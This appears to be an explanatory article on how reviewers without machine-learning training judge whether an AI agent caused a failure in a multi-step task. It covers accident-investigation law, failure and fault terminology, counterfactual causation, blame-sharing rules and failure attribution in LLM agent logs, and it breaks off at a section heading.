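# How people without machine-learning training judge whether an AI system was at fault in a multi-step task

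## Reviewers, multi-step decisions and the words for what went wrong

AI systems now drive vehicles on public roads and carry out programming and research jobs that can run to hundreds of steps. When such a task fails or ends in an accident, someone has to decide whether the system contributed. Often that person is an accident investigator, a judge, an insurer or an expert in the field where the system worked. They may know a lot about roads, aircraft or nursing but nothing about machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

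A reviewer is a person who judges an AI system's decisions after the fact. A reviewer without machine-learning training must trace the outcome to a decision, choose a standard for judging whether that decision was faulty, and decide whether to believe an explanation of the system's behaviour. People easily misunderstand one another when they argue about fault, partly because the word can mean a defect, a cause or a reason to punish someone.

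### Who reviews, and what each must decide

In *Explainability*, their guidance on automated vehicles, Omeiza and Kunze separate accident investigators, insurers, regulators and system auditors from the developers and technicians who build and repair the vehicles. All of them may need an account of what a vehicle did, but for different decisions.

Safety investigators look for the causes of an accident to prevent another, an approach long used in aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not assigning blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Courts and disciplinary bodies can still take up the same accident, but the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO,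 requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) follows the same principle on roads, railways and water as well as in the air. Under the NTSB's investigation rules (2022), investigators establish the facts, and the Board determines one or more probable causes and issues safety recommendations. There are no opposing parties. A company whose product was involved in the accident may join the investigation if it can supply qualified technical staff, but its representative may not hold a legal position or represent claimants or insurers. NTSB guidance also excludes people pursuing litigation. Investigators who lack machine-learning knowledge can therefore get help from people who have it, though those people may well work for the company that built the system.

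Britain has written a similar role into law for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors who investigate an incident "to try to determine what caused it (but not to determine blame or liability)". They must be civil servants, and the section that creates the role sets no technical qualification. They can, however, enter premises, use computers there to get information, and require people there to help them understand what they find. An undated official copy of the Act marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force.

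Cause and liability are only partly separated, because an inspector's report may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, as long as the inspector expresses no opinion on blame. The Act leaves the question of whether a court may use the report to later regulations. APIL, the British association of personal injury lawyers, supports no-blame investigations and wants their factual findings to be available or admissible in civil claims. It has a clear interest in this, since an injured person who sues may have no other detailed account of what the vehicle did.

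A court has to decide whether someone is legally liable, and in Britain it may first have to settle who or what was driving. With some exceptions, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the "user-in-charge", the person who could take control of a vehicle that is driving itself, from liability for how it drives. An insurer decides whether a policy covers the loss and whether to seek the money back from someone else, such as the manufacturer. A regulator can also open an investigation. A letter sent to Lord Tunnicliffe during the passage of the bill, published by the UK Parliament as *AV Bill 2nd Reading Follow Up letter*, discusses the independent inspectors' work alongside regulatory investigations, which determine whether sanctions should apply.

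Domain experts usually have to make a more practical decision about whether and when to keep relying on the system. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, describe a user named Pat, who might be a test pilot deciding when a human should override an AI-powered aircraft, or a carer deciding when to follow a system's advice about a grandparent. The system's overall accuracy does not settle Pat's problem, because Pat has to decide about a particular aircraft or grandparent. Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, adds judges, managers and professional auditors to the people who may have to make such assessments.

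### Decisions that build on one another

The agent is the AI system that makes the decisions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and its trajectory is the record of situations, actions and results in one case. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing errors in software agents, uses "trajectory" more narrowly, to mean the sequence of actions that the agents generate and execute. A crash investigator also needs the situations, because nobody can judge a braking manoeuvre without knowing what was in front of the vehicle.

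Programmers can write a policy by hand, but many agents learn theirs through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Developers let the agent act repeatedly, usually in a simulator, and score the results with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. If the policy is a neural network, it consists only of numerical settings, and a reviewer will learn very little from reading them. Training usually counts reward over a whole run, so a policy may accept a poor result now for a better one later, and a move that looks bad by itself may be part of a good plan.

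The agent that Khanna and colleagues used had to make this kind of trade. It played a strategy game of up to 40 rounds, and in each round it could buy buildings that produce troops or structures that raise its income. Money spent on income in round 3 can't buy troops that round, but it may win the game in round 30. To choose, the agent ranked the available purchases, predicted the opponent's reply and the resulting state of the board, did the same for the following round, and picked the purchase with the best prospects.

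In a sequential task, each decision changes the situation for later decisions. Dodge contrasts this with a "one-shot" decision, such as a program's prediction of whether a convicted person will reoffend. The program gives one answer from one person's data, and that answer doesn't affect the next person's case. A reviewer can therefore judge each prediction by itself, but can't do this with decisions in a sequential task, for several reasons.

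A mistake may become visible only several steps after it was made. *DeFA* (2026), an error-tracing method, gives an example from a job shared among agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. One agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, a second used the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the system gave the resulting count, which was wrong. A person reading the answer sees the problem at step 19, but the people who labelled the run by hand placed the mistake at step 16. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the step at which a bad outcome becomes observable may only be a consequence of an earlier error.

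Three steps are easy to check by hand, but real runs can have dozens or hundreds. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports these lengths and describes the decisive step as costly to label and often ambiguous. Finding it may also take substantial domain knowledge. This favours the reviewers considered here, who tend to have domain knowledge but lack technical knowledge.

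An agent can also recover from a mistake in a multi-step task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) notes that a run may contain several mistakes, only some of which lead to failure. A reviewer who works backwards from the failure and stops at the first apparent mistake may have found one that the agent had already corrected. To avoid this, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses an LLM as the reviewer, tells the model to consider whether an error made recovery unlikely and to skip later steps that only repeat or amplify an earlier mistake.

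Khanna and colleagues point out that Pat often has no objective ground truth to compare the agent with, because more than one response could have turned out well. A driver who meets an obstacle may reasonably slow down, stop or change lanes. If a reviewer would have stopped and the agent changed lanes, that difference alone isn't evidence that the agent made a mistake.

The hardest thing for reviewers to keep in mind is that an agent partly creates the situations it faces. In the strategy game, what the agent can buy in round 15 depends on what it bought in earlier rounds. A reviewer who looks only at round 15 may find that the agent made the best purchase available, and miss that its own earlier spending left it only bad options. Similarly, the speed at which a vehicle reaches a hazard limits the choices it has left.

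### A shuttle, a parked van and a pedestrian

A small invented case has most of these features. An automated shuttle comes up behind a van parked at the kerb. The van hides part of the pavement. The shuttle can keep its speed or slow down as it passes. With a chance of 0.002, or twice in every thousand passes, a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, and this chance is the same at either speed. If that happens, the shuttle must take a second decision, to brake or to swerve. How likely it is to hit the pedestrian depends on both decisions:

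| Passing the van | When the pedestrian appears | Chance of a collision once the pedestrian has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Kept speed | Braked | 0.50 |
| Kept speed | Swerved | 0.40 |
| Slowed | Braked | 0.05 |

In the example, the shuttle kept its speed, the pedestrian stepped out, and the shuttle braked but hit the pedestrian. The example does not cover a case where the shuttle slows and then swerves.

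All the numbers are invented. A real investigator would have to estimate them from simulation, test drives or records of similar incidents, and the other side's expert would dispute them. Because the numbers here are fixed, any disagreement between two reviewers must come from their concepts or their standards.

An untrained reviewer will look first at the moment the pedestrian appears, which falls between the two decisions. The video would show a person in the road and a shuttle that braked but did not stop in time. It would show much less of the earlier decision, because a shuttle keeping its speed past a parked van looks uneventful. Yet a shuttle that arrived slowly would have had a 0.05 chance of hitting the pedestrian, while the one that arrived at full speed had at least a 0.40 chance whatever it did next.

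### Failure, fault, contribution, blame, accountability

Software engineers have long distinguished the symptom of a problem from its source. In *Why Do We Test Software?*, the slides for their textbook on testing, Ammann and Offutt define a failure as external behaviour that does not meet the requirements, and a fault as a static defect in the software. An error comes between the two and is an incorrect internal state that the fault causes. They compare this to a medical diagnosis, in which the patient reports symptoms (failures) and the doctor looks for the ailment (the fault), and may find high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat (errors) along the way.

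Their example is a short program that should count the zeros in a list but mistakenly starts with the second item. It correctly returns one for the list 2, 7, 0, but incorrectly returns zero for 0, 2, 7. The defect is there both times, but only the second list exposes it.

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". The wording is useful to anyone who has to conduct an inquiry, because it makes the fault a conclusion that somebody reaches and somebody else can contest. Their account also contains some traps that a reviewer could walk into:

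- A system can fail while it complies with its specification, if the specification did not describe properly what the system was for. A shuttle whose specification never mentions blocked views could meet every line of it and still be unfit for a street with parked vans.
- A failure in one component acts as a fault for the next. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, that is a failure of the camera software, and the planning software then works from a false picture. "The AI was faulty" has no clear meaning until someone says which part of the vehicle is under discussion.
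- Many faults in large software systems are hard to reproduce, because they show themselves only under rare combinations of inputs and internal conditions. An investigator who replays the accident and sees the shuttle behave well has not ruled out a fault.

These definitions depend on requirements, and there may be none detailed enough to cover a learned agent's decisions. Nobody writes down the correct purchase for round 15 of a strategy game, for instance. Khanna and colleagues, who had game players with no AI training look for faults in an agent, therefore adapted the terms. They define a failure as a decision, visible to the user, that is inadequate by that user's standards, and a fault as erroneous reasoning by the agent, which an explanation would ideally reveal. "Reasoning" here means the predictions and scores that the agent computes to choose an action. For example, their agent once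 predicted that the health of a player's base would increase over time, which the rules of the game make impossible.

The adaptation makes the terms usable by someone like Pat, who has standards but no specification. But two experts with different standards can disagree on whether the shuttle's speed was a failure, and by this definition both are right. That is acceptable for Pat, who only has to decide whether to trust the system, but not in court, where the shuttle's manufacturer will ask whose standards apply and why. The definition of a fault also has a weakness, because a reviewer who finds faulty reasoning in an explanation has found a fault in the agent only if the explanation reports what actually produced the decision.

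The two traditions combine well enough for a reviewer's purposes. A failure is a visible decision or result that falls short of the applicable standard, whether set by a specification, a law or an expert's judgement. A fault is a defect in the system or its reasoning that can produce a failure.

Neither word settles whether a decision made any difference to the harm. Contribution is the causal part a decision played in an outcome, whether or not the decision was faulty. The shuttle's departure from the depot that morning contributed to the collision in a minimal sense, but nobody would call it a defect. Blame is the further judgement that someone or something deserves censure for the outcome. Lawyers often use "fault" to mean something close to blame, so when an engineer testifies that she "found a fault", a jury may hear a judgement of blame that she did not intend.

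Omeiza and Kunze describe accountability as the ability to determine whether a system's decision complied with procedural and substantive standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. An accountable party is an identifiable person or body that must answer for a decision and bear the consequences. Omeiza and Kunze consider accountability difficult in automated driving because perception, localisation (working out where the vehicle is), planning and control all take inputs from different parties, and responsibility can end up with none of them. Even when an agent contained a plain fault and contributed to a death, the inquiry may not have established which company must answer for it.

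### Three cases that test the terms

Suppose the shuttle had slowed beside the van, braked as soon as the pedestrian appeared, and hit the pedestrian anyway. With a chance of 0.05, this would happen in about one of every twenty such encounters. Suppose the reviewer also considers both decisions sound. If the shuttle is required to hit nobody, the result is a failure, but neither decision was a failure, and the collision alone does not show fault. The shuttle's movement still contributed to the injury. Blame may be inappropriate, but the operator may well still be accountable and have to pay. A reviewer who infers a bad decision from the injury gets this case wrong, and that mistake is tempting when someone has been hurt.

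Suppose the shuttle slows down because its software mistakes a red advertisement on the side of the van for a stop sign. No pedestrian appears, the shuttle drives on, and a reviewer who watched the video would approve of the caution. The fault is still real, and the shuttle might not slow down for a plain white van. The case resembles the counting program that happened to receive the list 2, 7, 0. Khanna and colleagues use the term "lucky guesses" in this context, and Dodge wants people to be able to tell whether an AI system makes good decisions "for the right reasons". A reviewer cannot tell that from the outcome or the video, and needs either some access to the reasoning or many more runs with different vans.

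In the remaining case, the shuttle keeps its speed, the pedestrian steps out, and the shuttle brakes and stops in time, as it would on half of such occasions. If the reviewer's standard called for slowing down, keeping speed was a failure even though the shuttle stopped in time. Khanna and colleagues state explicitly that a bad decision remains a failure even if the agent later makes good enough decisions to overcome it. Avižienis and colleagues describe a related case in which a wrong value inside the machine disappears before it affects anything the system does. In their terms, this is an error without a failure, because the system's external behavior stayed correct.

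The near miss causes no harm, so the early decision cannot have contributed to any. An investigator can still learn as much about the shuttle's policy from the near miss as from the collision, because the shuttle made the same decision beside the van in both. The British Act lets its inspectors investigate an incident that only had the potential to cause damage, provided that someone notices and reports it.

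## Whether a decision contributed to the outcome

To judge whether the shuttle's speed contributed to the collision, a reviewer has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the shuttle had passed the same van more slowly. No recording shows that slower pass, so the reviewer has to reason about it. The usual ways of doing so work well for simple accidents but badly for machines whose parts back one another up or whose results depend partly on chance.

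### The but-for test and where it breaks

A decision is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the decision. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the philosopher David Lewis. Courts commonly start from the same test. Applying it requires specifying what the system would have done instead. If a shuttle had not kept its speed, it might have slowed a little, crawled, or stopped behind the van, and the answer may differ for each.

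An outcome usually has many but-for causes. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck the same person and dragged them along the road. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the investigation report notes that none of this would have happened if the human driver had not hit the pedestrian first. That is true, but the dragging also would not have happened if the robotaxi had stayed put after the impact. A but-for statement about one party does not clear another, and a reviewer should check which outcome the statement refers to.

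The test gives wrong answers when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Elimelech and colleagues use the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, where one match would have been enough to burn it. The forest would still have burned if either arsonist had not acted, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

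Engineers deliberately build in backups, so versions of this problem will come up often. Suppose the shuttle has a separate emergency brake that its software can call on. The software misses the pedestrian and never calls on the brake, and mechanics later find that the brake was broken. The software company can argue that calling on the brake would not have helped, and the brake company can argue that the software never called on it. Both are right under the but-for test, so each company can defend itself by pointing to the defect in the other's product.

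Both of those defects led to omissions, and it is easy to find other omissions that pass the but-for test. The collision would not have happened if a passer-by had shouted, or if the city had banned parking on that street. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) gives a real example, the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Volvo, which made the car, argued that its own collision-avoidance system would have prevented the crash, and that Uber had turned the system off to test its own software. Volvo had an obvious interest in saying so. If Volvo was right, the missing system was a but-for cause, but so was the distracted safety driver's failure to brake in time, and critics also blamed the layout of the road. To pick out the omissions that matter, a reviewer has to decide who ought to have done what, which causal reasoning alone can't determine.

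### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Their definition keeps the but-for idea and also lets a reviewer change several things at once. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) restates it in a simplified form that suits the emergency-brake case.

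The reviewer first writes down a causal model M, which consists of variables and equations that give each variable's value from the values of others. Here S is 1 if the software calls on the brake, B is 1 if the brake works, and C is 1 if there is a collision. The equation for C gives C = 0 if S and B are both 1, and C = 1 otherwise. The context u is the background facts of this case, which make S = 0 and B = 0, so C = 1. An intervention, such as [S ← 1], sets a variable by hand, and the equations then determine the rest. The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", so (M, u) ⊨ C = 1 means that there was a collision in this case.

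A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** for some other values x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ. Changing X, and nothing else by hand, makes the outcome go away.
- **AC3:** no smaller part of X meets AC2.

Setting only S to 1 doesn't prevent the collision, because the brake is broken, and setting only B to 1 doesn't prevent it, because the software never activates the brake. Setting both to 1 does prevent it, so the actual cause is the pair. By the convention that Yaacov and colleagues follow, each part of an actual cause counts as a cause, so both companies' defences fail, as do the two arsonists' defences for the same reason.

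The case of Suzy and Billy needs the full definition, in which AC2 also allows the reviewer to hold some other variables W at their actual values w: [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No such choice of facts makes Billy's throw a cause. Similarly, a shuttle that hits a pedestrian has caused the injury even if the car behind would have hit the same person a second later. The simplified version can omit this clause because its models have only inputs and an outcome, with no events in between to hold fixed.

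Halpern and Hana Chockler added a measure called the degree of responsibility. In the simplified version, a variable's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it, or 0 if no actual cause contains it. The software and the brake each get 1/2. In a committee vote of 11 to 0, six people would have to change sides to alter the result, so each voter gets 1/6. In a vote of 6 to 5, each of the six people in the majority gets 1. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so an insurer can't use them as percentages of a bill.

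The answer also depends on what the reviewer put in the model. A reviewer who assumes that emergency brakes work, and so leaves B out, will find the software alone responsible to degree 1. The equation for C was easy to write only because the story specified what would have happened in each case, which is seldom known for a real collision.

### What the chances can settle

The shuttle's chance of a collision was 0.50 if it kept its speed and braked, 0.40 if it swerved instead, and 0.05 if it slowed beforehand. These probabilities don't show whether this particular pedestrian would have escaped.

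The collision rates for each action still limit the answer. In 1,000 hypothetical encounters in which a pedestrian steps out, keeping speed and braking would lead to 500 collisions, and slowing would lead to 50. This example assumes that each encounter has a definite result under each action, although only one result can ever be observed. If all 50 collisions under slowing fall among the same 500 encounters, slowing would prevent 450 of the 500 collisions, or 0.90 of them. If none do, it would prevent all 500. The chance that slowing would have prevented the actual collision is therefore between 0.90 and 1.

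Swerving would have led to 400 collisions. If all 400 fall among the 500 encounters in which braking failed, swerving would have prevented only 100 of the 500 collisions that happened. If they all fall among the 500 encounters in which braking worked, swerving would have prevented all 500. The proportion of collisions that swerving would have prevented is therefore between 0.20 and 1.

In general, if p is the chance of a collision under the action taken and q the chance under the alternative, then

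max(0, 1 − q/p) ≤ chance that the alternative would have prevented this collision ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p).

Both chances must be estimated from encounters like this one. If the 0.50 came mostly from tests on wet nights and the accident happened on a dry afternoon, the range is useless for judging that accident. It matters less whether the same pedestrian would have stepped out in front of a slower shuttle. Over all passes, with or without a pedestrian, the chances of a collision are 0.001 and 0.0001, and their ratio gives the same lower limit, 0.90.

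A reviewer can narrow the range only by assuming something about how the results of the two actions are related. For example, if the reviewer assumes that the alternative never causes a collision that the actual decision would have avoided, the answer is the lower limit, 1 − q/p. If the reviewer instead assumes that the results are independent, like two separate rolls of a die, the answer is 1 − q.

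| Alternative | From the chances alone | If it never causes a new collision | If the results are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing beside the van | 0.90 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Swerving at the last moment | 0.20 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The choice hardly matters for slowing, but it decides the case for swerving, at least in a civil court where the standard is "more likely than not". The assumption that the alternative never causes a new collision is plausible for slowing, because a slower shuttle needs less room to stop, but much less plausible for swerving. Braking fails when the distance is too short and swerving fails when the pedestrian walks into the new path, so the two may fail in quite different encounters. More test drives would make the estimates of p and q more precise but leave the range nearly as wide. Evidence about this encounter would help more. For example, if the video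 shows that the pedestrian froze and the next lane was empty, a swerve would very probably have worked.

It is still unclear whether the late decision contributed to the collision, but the early one almost certainly did. Slowing would have cut the chance of a collision by 45 percentage points, and swerving would have cut it by 10.

A reviewer may still spend most of the inquiry on the swerve, partly because the video shows the danger at that point. A swerve is also easier to picture because nothing before it has to change, whereas to picture the shuttle slowing, the reviewer has to go back to a moment when nothing was wrong. A reviewer who works backwards from the impact also reaches the swerve first and finds that it might have saved the pedestrian. The figures can't rule that out, since the range runs up to 1.

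### Dividing blame among several decision-makers

The ranges for slowing and swerving overlap, so they cannot be treated as shares of a whole. Shares matter if different companies built the parts, for example if one company supplied the module that sets the shuttle's speed and another the module that reacts in an emergency.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare rules for such cases in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They use "blame" to mean a score for how much an agent's policy worsened the team's result, which does not imply criticism. They start from the shortfall Δ, which is how much better the team would do on average if every agent followed the best possible policy. For any group S of agents, Δ_S is the improvement if the members of S switch to their best policies and the other agents keep theirs.

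In the shuttle example, let the result be the chance of a collision, and assume that a slow shuttle can do no better than brake. Correcting the speed module alone then improves the result by 0.45, correcting the emergency module alone improves it by 0.10, and correcting both improves it by 0.45. The candidate rules are these:

- **Marginal contribution** gives each agent the improvement that correcting it alone would bring. This is close to a but-for test for policies.
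- **The Shapley value**, from the theory of cooperative games, takes the agents in every possible order, corrects them one at a time, and averages the improvement each brings when its turn comes.
- **The Banzhaf index** also averages the improvement an agent adds, but gives equal weight to every set of other agents that might have been corrected first.
- **Max-efficient rationality** hands out as much blame as possible without giving any group S more than Δ_S.
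- **Average participation**, which Triantafyllou and colleagues devised, splits each group's Δ_S equally among those members who can make a difference, and then averages over all groups.

| Rule | Speed module | Emergency module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf index | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.45 |
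| Average participation | 0.225 | 0.108 | 0.333 |

Under every rule, most of the blame falls on the early decision, but the emergency module's company could owe anything from nothing to almost a third of the total. Max-efficient rationality gives a range because several divisions satisfy it, so someone has to choose one.

To choose between the rules, Triantafyllou and colleagues list properties a fair rule should have. A rule is valid if it never assigns more total blame than the shortfall, and efficient if it assigns exactly the shortfall. Marginal contribution fails both tests here because it assigns 0.55 in blame for a shortfall of 0.45. Rationality means that no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have achieved. Average participation narrowly fails the rationality test because it gives the emergency module 0.108 when correcting that module alone would have gained only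 0.10. Symmetry requires equal blame for agents that contribute equally, and invariance requires none for an agent whose correction never helps. Performance monotonicity requires that an agent not get more blame for switching to a policy that makes the team do as well or better.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning blame can be efficient, symmetric, invariant and performance-monotonic at once, though each property sounds reasonable. In an invented case, a shuttle is certain to collide, and either its speed module or its emergency module could prevent the collision by changing its policy. Symmetry and efficiency therefore require a blame score of 0.5 for each. The emergency module's company then installs a new policy that takes over the controls completely and lowers the chance of a collision to 0.9. Correcting the speed module no longer makes any difference, so invariance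 requires that it score 0, and efficiency requires that the emergency module score the full 0.9. The emergency module's score has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 even though its new policy made the shuttle slightly safer, which violates performance monotonicity.

The Shapley value satisfies efficiency but not performance monotonicity. A regulator who wants companies to improve their products might prefer the opposite trade-off, but marginal contribution, which makes that trade-off, has the same weakness as the but-for test. In one experiment, four agents all made the wrong choice, and at least two had to change for the team to do better. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame to any of them. Average participation assigned some blame in such cases, but less as the number of agents that had to change together increased.

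All of this assumes that the reviewer knows each agent's policy, but in an investigation the reviewer has to estimate it from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that treating the estimate as the true policy typically assigns an agent too much blame, and that the excess grows as the estimate gets worse. They propose a safeguard that gives no agent more blame than it would get if its policy were fully known. They named it after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The drawback is that the safeguard assigns less blame in total.

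These scores also describe average performance over many runs. Two companies could use them to help settle a year of claims between them, but not to establish which module caused a particular collision.

### Searching simulated crashes for their causes

Elimelech and colleagues, at King's College London and Rice University, have applied actual causation to individual crashes of a simulated car. A neural network steers the car along a track with obstacles. The method removes obstacles, runs the simulation again and checks whether the car still crashes. It does not use the network's internal workings.

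An explanation, in their sense, is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, but no longer does so if any one of them is removed. Three restrictions prevent silly answers. An explanation can include only obstacles the car observed, since an obstacle beyond the crash site cannot have affected the crash. The car must also crash in the same way, for example into the same obstacle, because removing an obstacle may just lead to a different accident. The shape of the track stays fixed, so it is an implicit part of every explanation.

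The simplest search tries every combination of observed obstacles, but the number of combinations doubles with each added obstacle. The faster search first runs 100 to 300 simulations with random obstacles removed to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the same crash happens. An optional last step looks for a smaller group of those obstacles that also explains the crash.

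Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 crashes. On tracks with 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs and found explanations containing three obstacles. The fast search took 109 runs, about a tenth as many, but its explanations contained a median of 9.5 obstacles, too many to explain much. With the optional step and 200 sample runs, the search reduced the explanations to three obstacles in 399 runs. With only 100 sample runs, it needed 1,261 runs, more than the exhaustive search. *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, a press account in The Brighter Side of News, repeats the team's claim to have cut the effort by "orders of magnitude", which is true only if one ignores the sample runs.

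Yaacov and colleagues, from the same group, later improved the ranking by moving obstacles instead of only removing them. An obstacle now has a high degree of responsibility if a small shift would have avoided the crash. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old measure. The new measure gave them scores from 0.36 to 0.90, and the top three were exactly the ones in the explanation. Those three alone were enough to produce the crash on an otherwise empty track. The other two were but-for causes on the full track but were not part of the explanation, so whether an obstacle counts as contributing can depend on the test used.

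The main limitation for a reviewer of the shuttle is that these explanations consist only of obstacles. The method might return the van and the pedestrian, which the reviewer already knew about. The shuttle's own decisions are not variables in the model, so the reviewer can't use it to find out whether the early decision mattered more than the late one. Elimelech and colleagues plan to use richer models that represent how a run unfolds over time.

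The simulations also involve no randomness, so the same track always produces the same run, and one rerun is enough to show what would have happened. An investigator of a street accident would need the company's driving software and a simulator that can reproduce a pedestrian, and the result would be only as accurate as that simulator.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed run of software agents

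When agents are built on language models, the reviewer has a written log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the Who&When data set in 2025, with 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. In the paper, a mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive one.

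This is an unusual but-for test because it also assumes that the later actions are correct. Taken literally, it makes almost any early mistake decisive, even one that the agents corrected themselves, because a run without later mistakes will usually succeed. The people who labelled the logs used more ordinary judgement, looking for the agent mainly responsible and the step where it went wrong.

Three experts on AI agents each labelled a third of the logs and marked the labels they were unsure of, between 15% and 30% of them. They then discussed the uncertain logs until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. Before the discussions, they disagreed about some of the uncertain cases, partly because it can be a matter of opinion which of several mistakes was the most serious. The work took about 84 hours, including time spent visiting websites an agent had used to see whether the information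 was there. A reviewer without machine-learning training could check the websites, but the study did not test whether such a person could do the rest.

The study then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. When the model read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, it found the right step in 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a run, so a guess at the wrong step can still land on the right agent. The model did better when its answers were combined across many logs. On the runs of one hand-built system, it correctly identified the agent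 that made the largest number of decisive errors, whichever of the three ways of prompting was used. That is useful to a developer deciding what to repair, but much less so to someone investigating one failure.

Newer models score higher but have not solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) reports tests in which three 2026 models, reading step by step, found the labelled step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* claims that tracking how errors spread gives the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but finding the step was still much harder than finding the agent.

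*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the labels are part of the problem. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step that helped bring about the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code, so they would place the mistake at different steps. The paper concludes that a failed run often has no single true decisive step.

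They scored language models on how well the models ranked steps by expert agreement, and the models did much better than chance. They take this as evidence that the older tests made the models look worse than they are. That is plausible, but they used newer models and a more forgiving score at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. Some of the steps that only one expert marked may be ones the other two overlooked. Unlike the Who&When labellers, the experts never met to discuss their differences, so the figures can't separate oversight from real disagreement.

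Researchers can also avoid doubtful labels by planting errors themselves, so that they know where each error is. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, has 12,326 failed runs in which researchers inserted a controlled error, and *CatchBench* (2026) describes it as covering text, images and video. However, *DeFA* notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, and planted errors may differ from those that agents make by themselves.

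Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no one can tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it by reading logs. In one study they cite, agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. They want investigators to go back to a saved state partway through the run, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. Several recent methods do something like this, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported measuring whether the restored run matches the original when nothing has been changed.

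Their own test gives a reason to compare restored copies with the original run. They took 24 saved states of a task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a simple fixed program in place of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final result never differed in this test, so the mismatch might not have misled anyone about who caused a failure. Still, an investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem.

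A replay with the same random numbers can show what would have happened in this run. Many replays with fresh random numbers give only the chance of failure under the alternative, which is q in the shuttle example. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's own servers. For those models, the investigator would have a range, which could be as wide as the one for swerving.

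## The standard against which a decision counts as faulty

The shuttle's decision to keep its speed almost certainly contributed to the collision, but that does not make the decision faulty. To call a decision faulty, a reviewer has to say what the agent should have done instead and what standard that judgment is based on.

A fault baseline is the standard a reviewer uses to judge whether a decision was faulty. It might be the best possible policy, a careful human, a mathematical model of a driver, a set of written rules, the developer's specification, the previous version of the software or the agent's own predictions. People often adopt a baseline without noticing. For example, a bus driver who watches a video of the decision and thinks "I'd have slowed down there" is using her own driving as the baseline, which is a demanding standard if she drives well.

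### Four baselines for one collision

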